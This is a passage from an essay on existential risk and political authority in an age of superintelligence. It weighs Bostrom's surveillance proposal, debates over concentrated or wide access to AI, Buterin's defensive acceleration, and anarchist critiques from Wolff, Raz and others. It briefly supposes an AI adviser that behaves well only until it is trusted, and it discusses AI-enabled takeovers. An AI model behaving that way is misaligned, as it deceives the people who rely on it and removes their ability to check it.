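In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do something slightly harmful because they benefit from it, and the combined harm is devastating even if none of them is powerful. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours. He suspects that a saving worth less than 1 percent of income might tempt half of humanity to take part in something this harmful.

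Finally, in a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology has a hidden danger, so even people who cooperate well would go ahead with it. In 1954 American scientists expected a bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that the mistake was in this calculation and not in the earlier one that correctly showed a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere.

### Surveillance and world government

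Bostrom argues that stopping all technological progress would itself be a catastrophe, but that it makes sense to slow especially dangerous inventions and speed up protective ones. He also argues that changing people's motives would do little against Type-1 vulnerabilities. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from them by only 5 or 10 percent.

A simple case shows why that figure is so surprisingly low. Suppose 10,000 people would use a new weapon if they could. We don't know how many of them it would take to devastate civilisation, so we treat 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000 as equally likely ranges. We apply the same proportional rule within each range, so 1,000 to 2,000 is as likely as 5,000 to 10,000. Cutting the 10,000 people to 5,000 prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between 5,000 and 10,000, and the chance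 of that is about 7.5 percent.

Bostrom therefore turns to preventive policing and global governance. His example of extremely effective policing is a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom calculates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it could cover everyone on Earth for less than 1 percent of world output. With today's population, that would be nearly $1.2 trillion a year, or about 0.9 percent of a $128 trillion world economy. He does not claim that the price has fallen that far, and the figure does not include the loss of privacy.

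The system would also flag innocent people. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, is a would-be destroyer, and the AI wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag about 8 million innocent people, a thousand for every real plotter. Officers could clear most of them by looking more closely, but in an emergency they might act before checking. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of several cities, the public might well support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each real plotter.

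Policing within countries can't stop states from attacking one another, and some states would refuse to install the surveillance system. Bostrom therefore thinks the world also needs an authority that can reliably make states cooperate when civilisation is at stake. He concludes that this authority and universal surveillance would together stabilise most vulnerabilities. Both would have to be ready early, since a blogger could publish a dangerous discovery with only hours or days of warning. Governments might build the surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits that this would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", with the risk that somebody uses the system to impose totalitarian rule.

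Bostrom presents all this as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and leaves open whether other considerations outweigh it. Neither measure strictly requires control by a few. Voters could elect the people who ran the cameras, and Bostrom suggests designs in which several independent bodies must consent before the system operates. But he also notes that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, a single dominant superpower able to impose its will in an emergency would be enough, even if it had no legitimacy.

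### Wide access to superintelligence

Herd argues for concentrated control partly because he believes secure rulers would mostly be kind, and partly because he thinks wide access to superintelligence would be more dangerous. He thinks today's open-weight models, and probably the next generation too, may well make the world safer. But he worries about AI that can invent new weapons and build better AI, because no earlier form of power let people create new forms of power so quickly. Unlike a rifle, which gives a household a small, fixed amount of force, a superintelligence would let it develop new weapons.

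If many people had such systems, defenders would have to stop every kind of attack those people could invent. If there were 20 kinds and defenders had an independent 95 percent chance of being able to stop each one, they would have only a 36 percent chance of being able to stop them all. Herd also expects a large advantage for whoever uses a new weapon first, so people with no wish to rule might strike before somebody worse did. And the more people who are building stronger AI, the more likely one of them is to build something nobody can control.

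The alternative is to prevent people from making the weapons. Herd expects factories and computing sites to become smaller and to spread underground, underwater and into space, so inspectors would have to watch ever smaller places until they were watching nearly everything. Whoever ran the inspections would then hold the central control that wide access was supposed to prevent.

A compromise would give everybody fairly strong AI but let a few leading actors keep the strongest so they could stop the worst attacks. Herd doubts that this would protect anyone's independence, because an actor strong enough to stop every serious attack could also crush all opposition. He allows that weaker AI might make people harder to oppress, as widespread gun ownership might make them harder for an army to control. He also thinks encryption and AI monitors that anyone could verify might one day let many parties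 run the surveillance jointly, but he has not seen a convincing plan.

### Whether defences keep up

Cousin_it, Herd's opponent in the debate, replies that the power needed to threaten the whole world keeps rising, because everyone else's technology improves too. If somebody makes a virus in a basement, somebody else's AI can work out a cure. Bigger weapons should be easier for the authorities to spot. He admits that a small group could still invent something unstoppable, but he finds the danger from overlords much more certain. The Mongols and the European colonial powers killed on an enormous scale, and even now only a powerful country can build a nuclear weapon.

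The more damage a single successful attack can do, the more reliable a defence has to be. If a thousand groups attempt an attack each year and defenders stop 99.9 percent of them, one attack a year succeeds on average. A country can survive that if the attack kills a hundred people, but not if it kills a hundred million. Cousin_it is probably right about drones and most cyberattacks, which each do limited damage. Herd is worried about weapons that could cause a catastrophe in a single attack, so stopping nearly all attacks would not be enough.

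Cousin_it's examples depend on strong central defenders. Police drones shoot down the assassin's drone, and the US National Security Agency's AI stops the hacker. In the world he describes, the authorities have the best AI and citizens have enough to resist abuse and look after themselves. That is close to the compromise Herd distrusts, so the two disagree more about whether citizens' weaker AI would still be worth having than about whether anyone should be strongest.

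The balance between attack and defence also seems to differ by field. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, argues in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that AI will probably help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Programmers have neglected bugs partly because their time is expensive and new features make more money. If AI makes coding almost free, they can fix bugs as well as add features, and a small hospital could have AI agents installing its updates and watching its network all night. Attackers may still do well at first by adopting AI sooner.

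Barak is less sure about biological weapons. Attackers need materials, equipment and knowledge, and have to avoid detection, but lack of knowledge is a bigger obstacle than it is with nuclear weapons. He recommends early detection of outbreaks, faster vaccines and better protective equipment, all of which would also help against natural diseases. His judgements are informal and concern known kinds of attack, so they don't show what would happen with weapons that nobody has invented yet.

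### Building defences on purpose

People can influence the balance by choosing which technologies to develop. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued for this in his essay *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In a passage quoted by Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, Buterin complained that both sides of the AI debate had too many plans to save the world by giving a small group "extreme and opaque power".

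In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes an alternative he calls "decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (d/acc). He argues that people should speed up technologies that are more useful for protection than for attack and that don't require them to hand more power to a central authority. He accepts much of Hobbes's reasoning, and where attack is easy, he expects either catastrophe or a protector who takes charge permanently. He wants to make attack harder so that people don't need the protector.

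Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has caught earlier outbreaks in time, filters clean the air in most buildings, and pocket devices test the air for the new virus. About 60 percent of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they are infected, and the disease dies out within two months. Sixty percent can be enough because an epidemic shrinks once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. If filtered air had already cut that average to 2.4 and the cooperative 60 percent infected nobody, it would fall to 0.96. If filtered air had cut it only to 3, it would fall to 1.2, and the disease would keep spreading.

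The objection to his programme that Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They told him that the programme would be fine if we had half a century, but that superintelligence may be only about six years away, so we also have to slow the dangerous work down. Defences such as filters and vaccine plants also take years to build, while a developer can publish a model in an afternoon and can't recall it. Even someone who expects defence to win eventually therefore has a strong reason to delay access to the most dangerous systems if defences aren't ready.

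### When the guardian is the danger

John Locke compared people who submit to an absolute monarch for protection to people who guard against polecats and foxes but feel safe at the mercy of lions. Buterin makes a similar objection to Bostrom's freedom tag, arguing that central authorities are often the source of the risk. He mentions that government-funded virus research may have caused the Covid pandemic, though nobody has established this, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease spreads through the air. He considers armed forces the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and governments usually exempt them from safety rules.

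Central control of a weapon also gives people a reason to seize that control. Bostrom notes that during the failed Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters at one point held all three briefcases that controlled the country's nuclear arsenal. A universal surveillance system would be even more useful to whoever seized it. An AI that can recognise someone assembling a weapon can also recognise someone printing a leaflet, so the new controllers could use it against the people most likely to resist them.

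Herd argues that a balance of terror between several powers can't last indefinitely, since any possible accident or betrayal will happen eventually. The same reasoning applies to a guardian. If the people in control had a 1 percent chance of turning on everyone else each decade, the chance of it happening within a thousand years would be 63 percent. Herd can reply that rulers improve with time, so the risk shrinks. If the risk started at 1 percent and halved every decade, the total would never exceed about 2 percent. But defenders of wide access can say the same about attacks by small groups, provided that defences keep improving.

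### The race for sole control

No one holds sole control now, so somebody would have to win it. Barak tells a rough story, not a forecast, of how this could go wrong. After a terrorist attack carried out with AI, the United States government restricts all new models to developers' own research and national security. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme. Each side hears rumours about the other's progress, until one believes it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted to strike first. The story has the same structure as Bostrom's Type-2a vulnerability, in which the incentives facing powerful states cause the disaster. A policy meant to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists could therefore make war between governments more likely.

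We don't have a good estimate of that risk. Bostrom reports that President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war between one in three and one in two, while some prominent scholars think the risk of nuclear war has always been very low. Herd expects leading AI projects to sabotage their rivals, but his main comparison begins after someone has won.

Let q be the chance that wide access ends in catastrophe, s the chance that the struggle for sole control does, and p the chance that the winner turns out to be horrible. If all three outcomes are equally bad, sole control is safer only when q > s + (1 − s)p. With p at 5.5 percent, the midpoint of Herd's range, and s at 10 percent, q would have to be above 15 percent. If s were 30 percent, q would have to be above 34 percent. These values of s are illustrative, but they show that the struggle could easily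 matter more than the ruler's character. In Herd's favor, q should include the chance that somebody starts such a struggle despite wide access. A few countries might also agree to share control peacefully, which would make s much lower.

The case for control by a few depends mainly on the premise that small groups will be able to get a weapon that is devastating in a single use and impossible to defend against in time. Without such a weapon, people would be giving up their freedom for protection they don't need. The opposing case assumes that defences or practical obstacles will keep holding small groups back, as they have so far. If they stop doing so, pointing out the guardian's faults is not enough, because the alternative may be even worse. The record supports cousin_it's position for every technology we have had, but it is weaker evidence about superintelligence, which could remove the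 obstacles themselves. For superintelligence, Herd's premise is plausible but unproven.

### Restricting a few capabilities

A government can restrict one dangerous capability without taking control of everything else. Bostrom suggests requiring background checks for staff in some biology laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy the machines. Barak wants restrictions on AI to be narrow and aimed at risks we can measure. He expects limits on the information models provide about biological weapons only to allow time for building defences, because open models keep improving. Rules like these give a small group control over a few materials and skills, but little say over how other people live.

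Even a very broad restriction on AI need not put a few actors in control. If liability rules proved too weak, Buterin would accept a "soft pause" that could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies, at least one of them independent of any military, all signed an approval each week. Each approval would cover every such chip in the world, so the signatories could not shut down some users and spare their friends. Any one of them could still demand concessions in return for its signature. The scheme covers only large-scale hardware, so it would lose its effect if small computers became powerful enough.

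Narrow restrictions could grow into general control because dangerous AI becomes cheaper to build. If a system costs $1 billion to train today and the price falls to a third each year, it will cost about $1.4 million after six years. Inspectors who began with a dozen companies would by then have to watch thousands of organisations, and eventually perhaps individuals. Barak warns that very intrusive checks on whether people obey a pause might also concentrate power, and that a pause could entrench today's leading developers, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the states that already had the bomb.

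The nuclear example also shows that a restriction can last for decades without leading to control over everything. The states with nuclear weapons gained much influence, but they could not use bombs to run other countries' schools, newspapers or firms. AI differs because a system that could design a weapon could also do research, plan campaigns and replace officials. A restriction on AI can stay narrow if developers can remove the dangerous skills and release the rest. Otherwise, whoever is allowed to keep the full system gains an advantage in nearly everything, even if the restriction was only about weapons.

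## The anarchist argument against political authority

Anarchists argue that a ruler can be useful and still lack the right to command. Hobbes and Bostrom give reasons for wanting someone in charge, but on the anarchist view people might have no duty to obey a guardian with the strongest AI, even if it kept everybody safe. Anarchists say the same about elected governments, so their argument is hard to use as an objection specifically to control by a few.

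### Wolff's argument

Robert Paul Wolff (1970), in *In Defense of Anarchism*, gave the best-known modern version. He had once told his students at Columbia University that he would solve the basic problem of political philosophy, which is how a state can have authority over people who remain morally free. Halfway through the term he had to admit that he had found no solution, and he came to believe that no state's authority could be justified. In numbered premises, his argument runs roughly like this:

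1. Anyone who can choose and reason has a duty to be autonomous, which means making the final decision about what they ought to do.
2. A state claims authority, the right to have people obey its commands because it gave them.
3. Someone who accepts this claim lets the command settle what they ought to do, and so gives up the final decision.
4. Therefore, nobody can both accept a state's authority and fulfil the duty to be autonomous.
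5. The duty to be autonomous comes before any duty to obey.
6. Therefore, no state has legitimate authority over autonomous people.

A person who is autonomous in this sense still accepts moral limits, listens to advice and may get things wrong. Wolff compares her to a mathematician who accepts a colleague's proof after seeing for herself that it works, unlike someone reading an explorer's report, who has to take the explorer's word for what he saw.

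Wolff's anarchist may do what the state tells her, out of prudence and because order is valuable. She treats the laws of her own country as an American on holiday in Britain treats British law. Similarly, a passenger on a sinking ship might follow the captain's orders about the lifeboats because everyone else is following them and confusion would be dangerous. He would follow another passenger's orders for the same reason if everyone else were following those.

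Wolff weakens premise 1. He accepts that patients can reasonably let a doctor's judgement about their health replace their own, and he even wonders whether refusing to do so is ever reasonable in a world of technical expertise. If the duty allows exceptions for deferring to people who know more than we do, it might also allow deferring to a state with good experts.

Critics have attacked Wolff's premise about autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* (2007, revised 2021), John Horton finds it highly implausible that autonomy should always override other values. A. John Simmons, himself a philosophical anarchist, calls the argument a "failed attempt" because it seems to rule out promises and contracts too. If you promise to help a friend move house on Saturday, you can't treat the matter as open when Saturday comes. A reviewer in the journal *Social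 Anarchism* doubted that people are as separate from one another as Wolff's idea of the self requires.

### Unanimity and home voting machines

Wolff allows one exception, a unanimous direct democracy, in which everyone votes on every law and a law passes only if all agree. Citizens then face only laws they have willed themselves, though they may still dislike the results. Suppose a community agrees unanimously on principles for settling economic disputes by arbitration, and the arbitrators then rule against one of its members. Wolff thinks the arbitrators have real authority over her and she is still autonomous, because she chose the principles they applied.

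But a single vote can block any law. If each citizen had an independent 99 percent chance of supporting a proposal, 100 citizens would pass it about 37 percent of the time, but 1,000 citizens would pass it only about once in 23,000 attempts. Wolff thinks a system requiring unanimity could last for some years in a group with a shared ideal, such as a kibbutz, or among businesspeople who all gain from the same rules. He doesn't expect any state to adopt it, since it works only where people already agree.

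Majority rule deals with disagreement, but those who lose the vote have to live under a law they rejected. They may have promised in advance to accept the majority's decisions, and Wolff agrees that such a promise would bind them. But he calls it voluntary slavery and argues that they could equally well have promised to obey a different dictator every day, chosen by lot.

A majority may not have a consistent will. Wolff imagines a conservative who prefers laissez-faire capitalism to the welfare state and the welfare state to socialism. A liberal ranks the welfare state first, socialism second and laissez-faire last. A socialist ranks socialism first but prefers laissez-faire to the welfare state, which he thinks has the faults of both. Laissez-faire then beats the welfare state, the welfare state beats socialism, and socialism beats laissez-faire, each by two votes to one. If they vote on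 two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting decides the outcome.

Citizens of a large country can't all meet, so they elect representatives. Wolff doubts that this lets people rule themselves. If an election has four issues, with three, four, two and three serious options, voters could hold 72 different combinations of views. It would take 72 candidates to ensure that every voter could find one who agreed with them on all four issues.

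Wolff's solution, which he said he meant "a good deal more than half in earnest", was to attach a voting machine to every television set. The machine would check the voter's thumbprint and send the vote to a computer in Washington. Each evening, every channel would broadcast a debate on the week's bills, with briefings on technical questions, and a Public Dissenter would make sure people heard unusual views. The nation would vote on Friday. Wolff expected chaos at first, but thought people would quickly become more responsible once they saw that their votes made a difference.

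The voting machines Wolff proposed would remove the need for representatives, but bills would still pass by simple majority. By his own argument, people who voted against a bill would have no duty to obey it.

### Consent, fair play and gratitude

Simmons reaches a similar conclusion without premise 1. He accepts that people can bind themselves to obey, but argues that most haven't. *State-Tolerant Anarchism*, a 2023 book chapter, sides with him against Wolff. It argues that a state to which everyone had consented would be legitimate, so philosophical anarchists should claim only that no existing state is legitimate.

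Few people have expressly agreed to obey their government, apart from those who swore an oath on becoming citizens. John Locke thought that living in a country counted as tacit consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025), Simmons replies that silence or inaction counts as consent only if everyone understands it that way, it is clear how and when to consent, consenting is easy, and the consequences of refusing aren't too harmful. Silence can meet these conditions when the chair of a board meeting asks for objections, but staying in the country of your birth usually doesn't. David Hume compared it to staying on a ship after being carried aboard asleep, when the only way to leave is to jump into the sea.

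A terrible alternative doesn't always invalidate an agreement, since people who buy health insurance because they fear going without it still owe the premiums. But they know they are signing a contract, so the example answers only the objection that the alternative to agreeing is too harsh. Harry Beran proposed that states formally ask their members for consent and reserve a territory for those who refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that until states do this, his position is roughly the same as Simmons's.

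Other philosophers appeal to fair play. They argue that if people restrain themselves under the rules of a joint scheme and you benefit, you owe them the same restraint. Robert Nozick imagines neighbours who run a public entertainment system and assign every adult a day to broadcast. You have enjoyed the programmes but never agreed to take part, and Nozick thinks you don't have to give up your day. Simmons stresses the difference between accepting a benefit and merely receiving it. Everybody in a country receives the protection of the state's army, including people who never wanted it.

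George Klosko replies that entertainment is trivial, whereas states supply goods that nobody can live well without. He thinks receiving such goods creates a duty if they are worth the burden of supplying them and everyone bears a fair share of it. Simmons answers that Klosko has replaced the appeal to fairness with a duty to help supply essential goods. Someone might fulfil a general duty to help others by giving to Amnesty International instead of paying taxes.

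The argument from gratitude goes back to Plato's *Crito*, in which Socrates refuses to escape from prison, partly because he owes his upbringing and education to the laws of Athens. Simmons objects that we owe gratitude mainly to people who made a special effort for our sake, and governments don't provide most benefits that way. A benefactor also can't choose how we repay her. If a neighbour pulls you out of a river, you owe her thanks and perhaps help when she needs it, but she can't order you to paint her fence.

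According to Simmons in *Obligation, political* (2019), anarchists and other sceptics conclude that all or most citizens have no political obligations, even in just or decent states. An argument that reaches this conclusion by ruling out proposed grounds for authority can miss a ground, and several weak grounds might support authority together. *Authority, Plurality, and Anarchist Scepticism* makes a similar point against Simmons. Simmons stresses that people have many kinds of reasons, which can conflict, and the paper argues that legitimate authority can likewise have several sources, including distributive justice.

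### The vigilante

The philosopher Michael Huemer asks his students to imagine living in a crime-ridden neighbourhood where nobody does anything about the crime. As Econlib (2011) describes the exercise, you hunt down criminals and lock them in your basement. After a while you bill your neighbours for this service and threaten to lock up anyone who won't pay. Most people find this outrageous, but you have punished crime and collected taxes, as a simple government does. *Political Authority with a Good Sense of Huemer (Part 1 of 2)*, from the Center for Stateless Society, quotes a version from Huemer's book in which you also point out the pistol on your hip.

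Huemer's argument starts from moral judgements that most people already share, as Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* explains, and adds the premise that we should judge governments by the standards we apply to individuals. It needs no theory of autonomy or consent. Anyone who defends the state has to find a relevant difference between it and a vigilante.

The obvious differences between the vigilante and a government are trials, published rules and elections. Suppose you publish a list of crimes, give suspects a fair hearing and let the street vote on your fee. A neighbour who never agreed to any of this can still ask why the others' votes entitle you to his money. But the arrangement is also less outrageous than before. If there were no police at all and nearly everyone on the street had voted for a patrol, many people would accept a small compulsory fee. The original vigilante's conduct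 is wrong partly because he acts alone and answers to nobody.

Huemer also compares government to an especially large and overbearing corporation, according to Cato Unbound (2013), an online magazine that hosted a debate about his work. A company that used advanced AI to police a city and forced residents to pay for it would therefore need the same justification as the government it replaced.

### Chomsky's burden of proof

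Noam Chomsky, the linguist and political writer, makes a more modest demand. In interviews he has described anarchism as the view that anyone with power over others has to justify it, and that people should dismantle any hierarchy that nobody can justify. His usual example of power that passes this test is an adult who grabs a small child about to run into the road.

Chomsky's test applies to husbands, employers and the owners of AI systems as well as states, but it proves less than the other arguments. Wolff and Simmons try to show that attempts to justify the state fail, whereas Chomsky mainly puts the burden of justifying it on its defenders. He leaves open how strong a justification has to be and who should judge it. A conservative might put the burden on the critics instead, arguing that an institution that has lasted for centuries probably has uses they haven't noticed.

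### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz gave the most influential reply to Wolff. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks whether anyone could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He thinks an authority can justify this by serving the people under it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out this service conception in three theses. Under the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directives on reasons that people already have, such as their reason to contribute a fair share to the common good. Under the normal justification thesis, the usual way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would probably act on those reasons better by following their directives than by deciding for yourself. Under the preemption thesis, a directive replaces your own weighing of the reasons instead of counting as one more reason to weigh.

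Suppose you can tell whether a building is safe 70 percent of the time and an inspector can do so 90 percent of the time. If you always follow her, you will be right 90 percent of the time. If you follow her only when you agree, you are following your own judgement and will be right 70 percent of the time. To benefit from her skill, you have to accept her decision when you disagree. Raz makes an exception for clear mistakes, which you can spot without repeating her whole assessment.

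Raz's reply can target premise 3. A person who has considered her own limits and decided to follow the inspector has used her judgement well, so she hasn't given up her autonomy. The reply can also target premise 1, since insisting on your own opinion of the building may be wrong if other people have to live in it.

Wolff could answer that she has kept the final decision, because she would stop following the inspector if the inspections got worse. In that case she treats the inspector like the captain of the sinking ship, whose orders are worth following but who has no right to her obedience. Egoumenides (2014), in *Philosophical Anarchism and Political Obligation*, agrees with Raz that authorities must exist for the people, but insists that choosing one's political relations also has value.

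Raz concedes a great deal to the anarchists. Under his test, a state has authority over a person on a given subject only if its directives improve on that person's own judgement. A pharmacologist who understands a drug better than the regulator does might have no duty to follow the regulator's rules about it. Raz therefore denies that existing states have the general authority they claim.

His test may also be too easy to pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Stephen Darwall's example of a client who would do better by following her financial adviser's instructions. She may be foolish to ignore them, but the adviser has no standing to demand that she comply. Thomas Christiano offers a more troubling case, in which George, an opponent of the Nazis, agrees to run a weapons factory for them. He is so incompetent that production will be slower under him than under any other manager,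 so he can best obstruct the Nazis by following their orders. The test therefore seems to give them authority over him.

Raz could answer that someone can have the power to give you a duty without having a right to rule you. N. P. Adams proposes that an authority must also be trustworthy and accept responsibility for its effect on what other people have reason to do. The Nazis would fail this condition, but it is Adams's addition to Raz's test.

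### A superhuman adviser

If following an AI adviser's directives always served people better than using their own judgement, on everything from taxes to marriage, the normal justification thesis would hold for everyone on every subject. The pharmacologist would lose her exemption, and the limits that made Raz's theory modest would disappear.

Raz has a further condition, that authority does not extend to matters on which deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well. Government psychologists might choose better friends for a man than he would, but it would still be better for him to choose his own. A perfect adviser, however, would take this into account and leave people alone whenever that served them better, so their independence would extend exactly as far as the adviser thought best. Raz could insist that people should decide for themselves where the boundary lies, even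 if they get it wrong, but this would give Wolff much of what he wanted from premise 1.

Raz also requires that people be able to know that an authority is legitimate. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani explains this as being able to form reliable beliefs about the authority's legitimacy, and criticises Raz's use of the condition. The public could check the adviser's record. If they tested a random sample of 300 directives and found no mistakes, they could be 95 percent confident that its error rate on similar questions was below about 1 percent. They would still learn little about rare decisions, or about an adviser that behaved well only until people trusted it. Some of its best directives might look like mistakes to people who couldn't follow the reasoning. Even a perfect adviser could therefore have no authority under Raz's theory, because nobody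 could verify that it was perfect.

Suppose people could verify it. If the adviser could explain its reasons, they could accept them as a mathematician accepts a proof and remain autonomous. If its reasons were beyond human understanding, they would have to take its word, as with the explorer. Wolff's concession about doctors seems to permit this for one subject at a time. But the adviser is better on all subjects, so the same concession would allow people to give up their autonomy completely, which Wolff says is out of the question. (Bakunin was willing to consult experts but not to let them rule.)

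The adviser would need to command people only if they refused its advice, and Raz's test shows merely that refusing is a mistake. A woman who ignores perfect advice about her diet harms herself, but it doesn't follow that the adviser may lock her fridge. If her refusal endangers other people, that danger may justify force, but the adviser's superior judgement is only evidence of the danger. Always being right is therefore not enough to give anyone a right to rule. Herd's secure ruler would have an even weaker claim, since he could ignore his honest adviser and give whatever orders he liked.

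### Equal votes

Raz's test also fits democracy poorly, as *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues. Many people think that an elected parliament has a better claim to obedience than a cleverer but unelected committee. Christiano explains this by political equality, and his argument challenges both Wolff's treatment of outvoted minorities and Simmons's demand for consent.

People who live together need a shared system of property, education and law, but they disagree about what would be just, so nobody can get their way on everything without somebody else losing out. Giving each person an equal say is a fair way to decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christiano thinks that someone who then defies the result claims a right to settle the matter that overrides everyone else's equal right. She has a duty to comply because the assembly decided, even if she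 thinks the law is bad. Contrary to premise 3, deferring to the majority need not be a failure to think for herself, because she may have good reason to treat her fellow citizens as equals.

Critics ask why this kind of equality should take priority over other kinds of justice, such as fair taxation. Christiano replies that people need to be able to see that their society treats them justly. They will keep disagreeing about which taxes are fair, but they can all see whether everyone had a vote. The same principle limits what a majority may do, so a law that took the vote away from a minority would have no authority.

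Huemer answers with the example of a group at a bar who vote that you should pay for everybody's drinks. Everyone had an equal vote, but you don't owe them the money. Christiano can reply that the group didn't need a common decision, since each person could have paid for their own drinks, whereas people who share a river need common rules about pollution. But states decide many things that people could settle separately or in smaller groups. Simmons thinks it is not unreasonable to prefer small-scale and less coercive forms of cooperation.

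The argument also assumes that it's already settled who should vote together. A region with a tenth of a country's population might lose every national vote on its language but win easily if it voted alone. Equal votes also don't guarantee equal influence. In Wolff's case of the three voters, the person who sets the order of voting has more influence than the other two.

### Coordination and public goods

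Another defence of the state is that people need a state in order to act together. This defence challenges Simmons's premise that only consent can give someone the right to impose duties, because if a task is urgent enough, people may have no right to hold it up by refusing consent.

Wolff's example of the sinking ship addresses part of this defence. When everyone else drives on the left, a driver has good reason to do the same, whether or not anyone has a right to command it. In *Response to a Response* (Cato Unbound, 2013), Tom Palmer also accepts Huemer's argument that people can form conventions without a coercive authority.

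Public goods are harder because people can gain by not contributing. Suppose that every $100 a town of 1,000 people spends on flood defences prevents $300 of damage, shared equally among them. If everyone pays $100, each person gains a net $200. But each person's own payment saves them only 30 cents, so they would be $99.70 better off keeping the money, whatever the others do. Paying for the flood defences therefore mostly helps other people, unlike following the crowd on a sinking ship, which helps the person who does it. Nicole Hassoun, in Cato Unbound's *Arguments vs. Wisdom in Political Philosophy* (2013), argues that coercion may be justified if it is a good way of solving such problems, even if the alternative is much milder than Hobbes's war of all against all.

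Huemer accepts that people may use force in an emergency. If a lifeboat is filling with water and the passengers won't bail it out, you may force them to, but you may not go on to force them to stop eating unhealthy snacks. A state that relied on this argument could collect money for flood defences, but it would need a separate emergency to justify each of its other laws. Wolff would rely on volunteers, even in war, and asks why a nation should continue to exist if its people don't wish to defend it. He overlooks free riders, who may want the country defended but prefer that others do the fighting.

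Permission to use force is also different from a right to obedience. The town might be justified in collecting $100 from you even if its demand gave you no duty to pay. *Against Philosophical Anarchism* claims that anyone who calls a state illegitimate but justified must end up either accepting its authority or wanting to abolish it. But we make a similar distinction about a stranger who breaks into a car to save a trapped child. He is justified, but he gains no general right to give the owner orders.

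Simmons has another objection to judging a state by what it achieves. If one country annexed another by force and then governed it well, most people would still think the annexation was wrong. Defenders of the state reply that real annexations bring injustice and violence, which may explain this reaction. Advanced AI could weaken that explanation, because a government or company might use it to take over a country without killing anyone and then provide better courts and hospitals than before. If the takeover still seems wrong, good results are not enough to justify a state's authority.

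### Many rulers or few

If these arguments succeed, neither a dictator with an army of machines nor the Danish parliament has any authority. Wolff accepts this. In his view, even if democracy serves people's interests better, Americans are subjects of an alien power just as Spaniards were under Franco, and are merely luckier in their rulers. He thinks people who gave up on autonomy might sometimes do better to swear allegiance to a benevolent dictatorship than to a democracy whose majority tyrannises a minority. But he adds that states can be equally illegitimate without being equally worthy of support. To show that control by a few is worse than democracy, an anarchist therefore needs a premise about something other than authority.

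Wolff's account suggests a reason to prefer direct majority rule to dictatorship, if it is better for more people to be autonomous. He says that when citizens vote on laws directly, those in the majority remain autonomous because they live under a law they made. If 60 citizens out of 100 vote for a law, those 60 are autonomous. If a dictator decrees the same law, only the dictator is, even if the other 99 like it, because Wolff doesn't think liking a law is enough. This reason hardly applies to existing democracies, because Wolff denies that citizens make the laws that their representatives pass without instructions from them. By this measure, letting citizens vote on laws through the voting machines he describes would do more than elections to distinguish the United States from a dictatorship.

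Simmons's conditions for consent point to another difference between existing states and a world controlled by a few people. Emigrating is too hard for most people's residence to count as consent, but some people can do it. If a few people controlled the whole world, there would be nowhere else to go, so staying could never count as consent. Christiano's point about equality matters even to someone who denies that votes create a duty to obey, because an equal vote still shows people more respect than no vote. An anarchist could also adopt the republican objection to domination.

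Huemer doubts that constitutions can restrain governments, because no other organisation has the power to coerce them. A contributor to a symposium on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians asks whether governments are the only ones who could enforce a constitution. Strikers, soldiers and officials can sometimes enforce one now by refusing to cooperate. If AI systems did all of these people's work, Huemer's description would be much closer to the truth.

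## Rule by experts

Technocracy is rule by people whose claim to power is their technical or scientific knowledge. It extends to politics the deference that even people who accept no government's authority show to doctors, pilots and electricians. Its appeal is obvious after disasters like Mao's campaign to exterminate sparrows, which allowed crop-eating insects to multiply. Anarchists object that experts have no right to rule and would know too little to rule well. Advanced AI might defeat the objection about knowledge, since it could gather and process far more information than any committee could.

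### The bootmaker

Bakunin says in *God and the State* (written in 1871 and published posthumously) that he defers to the bootmaker about boots and to the engineer about canals and railways, but lets neither of them impose anything on him. He consults several specialists, compares their opinions and chooses the one that seems soundest. If he then follows an engineer's directions, he does so by his own judgment and only for as long as he thinks necessary.

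The engineer also needs boots, so the two take turns directing each other. Bakunin thinks nobody can grasp more than a small part of human knowledge, so he concludes that no one should have fixed authority over everything. If someone did master everything and tried to rule on the strength of it, he says, society would have to drive that person out, because everyone else would sink into slavery and imbecility.

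Boots are an easy case because a customer can feel whether they pinch, can try another shop next time, and hurts only his own feet if he chooses badly. A factory owner can't judge a boiler that way, and if he picks the engineer who tells him what he wants to hear, the boiler may explode and kill his workers. A town with one water supply can't let each resident follow the chemist they find most convincing. *When Decentralization Fails*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, an academy for technologists, criticizes the anarchist tradition for having no theory of when expertise is legitimate. This is a little unfair to Bakunin, who accepts expertise when it is voluntary, limited and open to criticism, but his account offers very little help to the workers or the town.

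### A government of scientists

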